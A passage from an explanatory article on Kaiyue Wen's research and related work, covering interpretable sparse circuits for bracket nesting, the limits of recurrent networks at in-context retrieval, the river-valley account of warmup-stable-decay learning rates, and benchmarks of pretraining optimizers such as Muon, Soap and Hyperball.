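This is close to the idea behind circuits, which Wen and colleagues do not claim to have refuted. They write that "it is still possible to develop circuit-level understanding about a particular model". If so, tracing a path across layers should sometimes explain behaviour that a single attention pattern does not.

A team at OpenAI has since provided a good test, which involves brackets. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of their weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. For each of 20 simple tasks, they then searched for the smallest part of the model that could still do the task, freezing everything else at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than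 those in ordinary dense models with similar overall performance.

In one task the model must decide whether to end a Python list with "]" or "]]", depending on whether the list is nested. Gao and colleagues traced the answer through three steps:

1. The vector for "[" marks the token as an open bracket.
2. A head in the second layer averages these marks over everything so far. Its query is almost zero and its keys are constant, so its attention is nearly uniform. It writes the average into the token's vector as a measure of depth.
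3. A head in the fourth layer compares this measure with a fixed threshold. Only if the measure is high enough does the head add a signal for "]]".

The pattern in step 2 is about as uninformative as the one in Corollary 1. A researcher who saw only that heatmap could tell that the head averages, but not what it averages or why. To explain that, the researcher would need to know what value the head carries and what the later head does with it.

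The explanation also led to two predictions. If the model averages over all earlier tokens, unmatched open brackets in an earlier comment should make it treat a flat list as nested, and Gao and colleagues fooled the model with such comments. The model should also treat a very long nested list as flat, because the extra tokens lower the average. Suppose each open bracket counts as 1 and the threshold is 0.1. Two open brackets average 0.2 among 10 tokens, which is above the threshold, but only 0.02 among 100. The full model did fail to produce "]]" on long nested lists, and so did dense models of similar ability.

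The long-list failure looks like a practical example of a problem in the proofs, though this is an interpretation that Gao and colleagues don't offer. Averaging dilutes the signal in both the uniform-attention construction and the sparse model. LayerNorm restores it in the construction, but in the sparse model the diluted average is combined with the rest of the token's vector and compared with a fixed threshold, without being restored. The sufficiency proof fails for standard GPT layers for a similar reason.

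The sparse models that Gao and colleagues trained need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, and the researchers do not expect such models to reach the frontier. They hand-picked three circuits that looked simple, and each took about a day of a researcher's time. They also think the bracket circuit would be hard to trace without examples made for the task, because its main components have 283 connections to the rest of the network. Still, their result supports the distinction that Wen and colleagues drew, because a circuit explained what one attention pattern could not.

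### Several explanations can pass the same tests

However, looking at more than one component does not guarantee a unique answer. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied simple feed-forward networks, not transformers, that were small enough to check every possible circuit. One network used two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

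They found 85 circuits within this network that each gave the right answer on their own. On average, they could assign logical operations to a circuit's neurons in about 536 ways consistent with the neurons' activity.

They also started from an algorithm and looked for it in the network. Their causal test copied a neuron's activity from one input to another and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. They tested two algorithms for XOR, and both passed perfectly, in a total of 159 different placements within the same network. Many of these explanations are incompatible because they differ on what the network computes along the way or where it does so.

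The problem became worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of readings rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several logical functions at once reduced the number, perhaps because fewer neurons were free.

XOR is an unusually hard case in which to find a single explanation. It has only four possible inputs, apart from small amounts of added noise, so there is little new behaviour against which to test rival explanations. Bracket strings and Python lists can always be made longer, which provides new inputs for testing. Gao and colleagues could use their circuit to predict failures on inputs they had not used to find it. Many rival explanations would presumably have failed that test, though theirs may not be the only one that passes. Méloux and colleagues suggest that uniqueness may not matter if an explanation is good enough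 for predicting or controlling a network.

Explanations of large language models are also often incomplete. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, reports that a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once, and that it typically explains 60–80% of the variation in a behaviour. One reason is that models often have redundant routes to the same output. The survey also covers attempts to make attention more readable by training heads to attend to only a few tokens. Performance stays close to the original, which suggests that much of the attention in ordinary models is unnecessary. This fits the 2023 paper's warning against reading too much into attention.

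Barez and colleagues propose judging explanations partly by their stability, such as whether the same method produces the same findings with different random seeds. The 40 initializations in the 2023 paper instead test whether training produces the same network twice. Gao and colleagues traced their bracket circuit in a single model, so it is unclear how often training would produce it again. The dense models' failures on long lists suggest they may also rely on averaging, but nobody has yet traced the same circuit in them.

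## Wen's later research on recurrent networks and pretraining

The 2023 paper proposed, as a next step, studying how the optimizer and the architecture affect which solution a network learns. Wen has since worked on both, but his later research is mostly about what an architecture can compute, or how far and how fast a training method lowers the loss. It reveals little about which algorithm a trained network uses.

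### What recurrent networks forget

A recurrent neural network (RNN) reads a text one token at a time and keeps information from earlier tokens in a state of fixed size. A transformer stores a key and a value for every token, so its memory use grows with the length of the text. RNNs therefore need less memory for long texts, and modern ones such as Mamba rival transformers on several tasks. In their ICLR 2025 paper *RNNs are not Transformers (Yet)*, Wen, Dang and Lyu (2024) worked out what RNNs lose by using less memory.

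The main limitation is in-context retrieval, or looking up information in the text the network has already read. Suppose a text assigns one bit to each of $n$ keys, and a question about one of the keys follows. There are $2^n$ such texts. A state of fewer than $n$ bits has fewer than $2^n$ possible values, so at least two texts must leave the network in the same state. With three keys and a two-bit state, for example, eight texts share four states. If "A=0, B=1, C=0" and "A=0, B=1, C=1" lead to the same state, the network gives the same answer about C for both, so one answer is wrong.

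Chain of thought, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer, cannot fix this. The network computes those steps from its state and the question, which are the same in both cases, so the steps are the same too. Wen and colleagues prove, under a mild assumption from complexity theory, that chain of thought does help RNNs with some other problems.

The order of the text matters because, if the question came first, the network could detect the right key and discard the rest.

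Their theorem covers associative recall, where the model sees a token again and must output the token that followed it earlier. An RNN whose memory grows more slowly than the length of the text fails on long enough texts, however long its chain of thought. A transformer of constant size can solve the task at any length, because attention can find the matching token directly. RNNs can still retrieve from short texts, and the length they can handle grows in proportion to the size of their memory.

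A task can also require retrieval implicitly. A graph is a tree if exactly one path connects every pair of nodes. Wen and colleagues show that checking this requires memory by using graphs with two hubs. Each of the remaining nodes has an edge to one of the hubs, and one last edge joins two neighbouring nodes, $k$ and $k+1$. The graph is a tree if these two nodes belong to different hubs, because the last edge then connects the two halves. Otherwise, the edge creates a loop and the halves stay separate. An RNN that reads this edge last must therefore store whether each pair of neighbours belongs to different hubs. A transformer can solve the problem by writing out a walk through the graph and looking up each next edge as it goes.

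The bracket task from 2023 would not expose this weakness, because its nesting depth is bounded and a network never has to store more than a fixed number of open brackets.

The gap is also one-sided. Wen and colleagues prove that a transformer can imitate an RNN that uses chain of thought. The transformer doesn't need many more parameters than the RNN, but it has to write many more steps.

### Two ways to restore retrieval

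One remedy is to let the RNN search its own context. It writes a search pattern, and a program returns the matching text. A search that only returns what came after a given token doesn't help the network find the token at position 500 if every second token is the same filler. Regular expressions, a standard language for search patterns, are more flexible. With them, even a simple RNN whose memory grows only with the logarithm of the input length can solve every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. It uses the text as external memory, writing down intermediate results and searching for them later.

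The other remedy is to add one transformer layer at the end of the RNN. This gives the network the same theoretical power and lets it perform simple retrieval without chain of thought. It is also more practical, because no training data exists for the search calls.

To test the theory, Wen and colleagues trained Mamba networks and transformers in the style of LLaMA 2 to decide whether a graph is a tree. The networks had 0.5, 1 or 2 million parameters, and the graphs had 16, 32 or 64 nodes. Neither architecture learned the task without chain of thought. Chain of thought improved both, but Mamba's accuracy fell sharply as the graphs grew, and the transformers did consistently better. All the models reached nearly perfect accuracy with search calls. Mamba with one added transformer layer performed about as well as the transformers.

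These results are in the direction the theory predicts, but the memory limit probably does not explain them. For 64 nodes, the proof requires a state of only about 61 bits, which would fit into two 32-bit numbers. Even a tiny Mamba network has a much larger state. More likely, the networks had enough room for the information but did not learn to store and use it reliably. The paper covers only what networks can represent, and Wen and colleagues leave training to future work.

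Wen and colleagues also tested language models of about 1.3 billion parameters on HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require combining two Wikipedia paragraphs. They compared the transformer Phi-1.5 with two models distilled from it (trained to imitate it), a Mamba model and a hybrid with only four attention layers. They selected 350 questions that every model answered correctly when given only the two relevant paragraphs, then added up to six irrelevant ones in random order.

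All three models got worse, Mamba the most, and the hybrid did significantly better than Mamba. When the relevant paragraphs always came last, just before the question, all three stayed stable, so the extra length alone cannot explain the drop. The hybrid's results suggest that a few attention layers can restore much of the missing retrieval ability in ordinary language too.

Wen also co-authored *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, a 2025 paper listed in the bibliography *Kaiyue Wen*. Wen and the other researchers found that adding a gate, which lets the network turn down a head's output, gets rid of attention sinks. These are tokens, usually the first in the text, that attract a lot of attention regardless of what they contain.

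### The river-valley account of learning rates

Most of Wen's research on pretraining, the long first stage of training a language model, is part of Marin, an open-source project. He has studied the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move in each training step. A common schedule lowers the rate gradually along a cosine curve, but this requires choosing the number of steps in advance. The warmup-stable-decay schedule (WSD) briefly raises the rate, holds it constant for as long as desired, and then lowers it quickly. The loss stays fairly high during the constant phase and drops sharply at the end, often below what a cosine schedule achieves.

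Wen, Li and colleagues (2024) explain this in *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates* by comparing the loss to a river valley. Lasting progress comes from moving along the river at the bottom, where the slope is gentle. Noise in the training data keeps pushing the weights up the steep hillsides. A high learning rate speeds up progress along the river but also makes the weights bounce higher. Lowering the rate lets them settle near the river, which reveals the progress they have already made.

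In the simplest example, the loss is $\gamma x_1^2/2 - x_2$, where $\gamma$ sets the steepness of the hillsides. The river is the line $x_1 = 0$, and the loss falls as $x_2$ grows. (The paper gives the line as $x_2 = 0$, which must be a slip.) For a straight river, Wen and colleagues prove that the expected loss after $k$ steps at a constant learning rate $\eta$ is approximately

$$L_{\text{river}}(\eta k) + \frac{(d-1)\,\eta\,\sigma^2}{2}$$

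Here $L_{\text{river}}(\eta k)$ is the loss at the point on the river reached after travelling for a time $\eta k$, $d$ is the number of parameters, and $\sigma$ is the size of the noise. The second term is the height above the river.

As a made-up example, suppose the river loss falls by $\eta$ per step and the height is $1{,}000\,\eta$. After 800 steps, a learning rate of 0.01 has lowered the river loss by 8 but adds a height of 10, so the total loss is +2. A rate of 0.001 looks better, with a total of −0.8 + 1 = +0.2. But if the first run drops its rate to 0.001, its height shrinks to 1 and its total loss falls to −7.

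The proof assumes plain gradient descent and noise only in the steep directions, but language models usually train with more complicated optimizers. So Wen and colleagues also looked for the valley in a real model, a GPT-2 with 124 million parameters. They trained it at a constant learning rate and measured the loss at points on the straight line between its weights after 20 billion and 25 billion tokens. The loss dipped in the middle, as it would between two opposite hillsides. When they lowered the rate over the same 5 billion tokens, the loss fell smoothly along the line. This fits the account well, but measurements along one line give very little information about a space with 124 million dimensions.

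Wen and colleagues explain the valley by the fact that some tokens are much more predictable than others, with predictable facts forming the river and uncertain choices forming the hillsides. In a toy language, each city has its own distribution of residents' names. They prove that the sharpness of the loss for a city, at the best solution, is one minus the sum of the squared probabilities of its names. The sharpness is only about 0.02 if 99% of the residents are called Ken, but 0.9 if there are ten equally common names.

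When they fine-tuned GPT-2 on this language, lowering the learning rate helped more for the more uncertain cities, though the correlation was moderate (0.388). For the predictable cities, it worked slightly worse than keeping the rate constant.

### WSD-S and Marin 8B

The account also led to an improved schedule, WSD-S. To continue training after a decay phase, standard WSD goes back to the weights from before the decay, which discards the progress the decay phase made along the river. WSD-S continues from the weights at the end of the decay and raises the learning rate again.

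Wen and colleagues tested WSD-S on models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. A single run of 200 billion tokens produced finished models at 50, 100 and 200 billion tokens, with losses at most 0.006 above those of separate cosine runs. The separate runs needed 350 billion tokens in total. WSD-S also did slightly better than WSD for the same total computation in nearly every comparison. Timing the decay badly could make a bigger difference than the choice of schedule. One small model's loss was 0.02 higher when the decay started just after a spike in the loss.

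For each model size, all the schedules used the same peak learning rate, chosen based on common practice. Wen later criticized a similar shortcut in comparisons of optimizers, so the small differences between schedules deserve some caution.

According to Wen, Marin 8B was trained with the WSD-S schedule. In May 2025 he called Marin 8B the best open-source model with 8 billion parameters. This use of WSD-S shows that the schedule is practical at a larger scale, but not that it beat the alternatives.

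### How much faster are the new optimizers?

An optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights. The standard choice, AdamW, adjusts the step size for each weight separately. Newer matrix-based optimizers such as Muon and Soap treat each weight matrix as a whole. Many of the newer optimizers were said to train models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, yet few developers of large models had adopted them.

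In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) found that weak baselines explained many of these claims. On a 100-million-parameter model, tuning only the learning rate of a widely copied AdamW recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast. They published the benchmark at ICLR 2026.

They compared eleven optimizers, including AdamW, on models with 130 million, 300 million, 520 million and 1.2 billion parameters. The amount of data ranged from one to eight times the Chinchilla optimum, a rule of thumb of about 20 tokens per parameter. To make the comparison fair, they tuned every optimizer in three phases:

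1. In six small settings, they varied one hyperparameter at a time, such as the learning rate or weight decay, and kept any change that lowered the loss by more than 0.003. They repeated this until nothing improved.
2. In six larger settings, they tuned only the hyperparameters whose best values had changed with scale.
3. For the 1.2-billion-parameter models, they extrapolated the best values from the smaller ones. A full search for AdamW at this size improved the loss by no more than 0.003.

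Using the same hyperparameters for every optimizer would have been unfair. For example, the best weight decay was about 0.6 for Lion but about 0.1 for AdamW.

They measured speed in tokens. If AdamW would need 13 billion tokens to reach a loss that Muon reaches with 10 billion, Muon's speed-up is 1.3×. The results were well below most of the earlier claims:

| Optimizer | Earlier claim | Up to 520M parameters | 1.2B parameters |
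|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | 2× | 1.3–1.4× | about 1.1× |
| Soap | 1.4× | 1.3–1.4× | about 1.1× |
| Mars | 2× | under 1.2× on average | – |
| Cautious AdamW | 2× | under 1.2× on average | – |
| Sophia | 2× | no significant speed-up | – |

Even 1.1× may overstate the practical benefit, because matrix-based optimizers need up to about 10% more time per step, which could cancel the gain. The gain also did not carry over to standard language tests, where the largest AdamW model averaged 67.15% and the Muon model 66.98%. Extrapolating to 7 billion parameters, Wen and colleagues predicted that Muon would be slightly worse than AdamW.

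They also warn against comparing optimizers before training ends, because the loss curves can cross while the learning rate falls. The river-valley account gives a reason to expect this, since one run can be further along the river than another and still have a higher loss.

### Does the advantage really shrink with scale?

Later work casts doubt on the decline. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) reports a steady speed-up of about 1.4× for the matrix-based optimizers Muon, Soap and Shampoo on models with 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. This depended on adjusting the learning rate and weight decay to the width of the network by fixed rules. In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, a study from NVIDIA, Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026) found that Soap and Muon consistently beat AdamW on models with several billion parameters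 and trillions of training tokens. This finding is hard to reconcile with the prediction that Muon would lose its lead at 7 billion parameters.

In a follow-up, Wen also blames the way weight decay was used. Weight decay shrinks the weights a little at every step. In networks with normalization layers, multiplying a whole weight matrix by a constant often leaves the output unchanged, so only the matrix's direction matters. A step of a given length turns a large matrix less than a small one. Weight decay controls the matrix's size and therefore how fast it turns.

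Wen and colleagues proposed Hyperball in 2026 to control this speed directly:

$$W_{t+1} = R \cdot \mathrm{Normalize}\big(W_t - \eta_t R \cdot \mathrm{Normalize}(u_t)\big)$$

$W_t$ is the weight matrix at step $t$, and $R$ is its initial size. $u_t$ is the update from an ordinary optimizer such as Muon, and $\eta_t$ is the learning rate. $\mathrm{Normalize}$ rescales a matrix to size one. Both the matrix and the update therefore keep a fixed size, and the learning rate alone determines how far the matrix can turn. At 1.2 billion parameters, Muon with Hyperball was 20–30% faster than AdamW, while Muon with weight decay was about 10% faster than AdamW.

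On a model with 8 billion parameters, Muon with Hyperball reached a final loss 0.04 lower than AdamW's. Wen and colleagues chose the hyperparameters for both runs by hand, so this is weak evidence by the standards of their own benchmark. The comparison also doesn't directly test the earlier prediction, which was about Muon with ordinary weight decay.

Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperball May Not Be a Free Lunch*, examined where Hyperball's gain comes from. They recorded how fast the weights turned under Hyperball, then adjusted the learning rate of ordinary Muon at every step to match. This reproduced part of Hyperball's typical pattern of starting slower and finishing ahead. They conclude that Hyperball's advantage comes mainly from the effective step size, not from an inherently better direction of movement. This conclusion is largely compatible with Wen's explanation, but it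 means Hyperball still needs a carefully chosen learning-rate schedule.

Optimizer rankings also depend on batch size, the amount of data the network processes before each update. Dang, Wen and Malladi (2026), in *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size*, tuned five optimizers separately at each batch size. Soap was best from 128,000 to 1 million tokens per batch, but at 2 million it fell to third, with a loss 0.021 higher than Shampoo's. They argue that adapting strongly to the shape of the loss speeds up progress but also amplifies noise, which matters less in large batches. They prove that the ranking can reverse like this in a simplified model even with ideal tuning. They also list Wen's 2025 benchmark among those that did not test whether rankings hold across batch sizes.

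This may help explain why another 2025 benchmark, by Semenov and colleagues, ranked Mars above Muon. Its most thoroughly tuned experiments used batches of at most 100,000 tokens, while Wen and colleagues used at least 400,000. Wen's group had already suggested that batch size was the main reason the two benchmarks disagreed.
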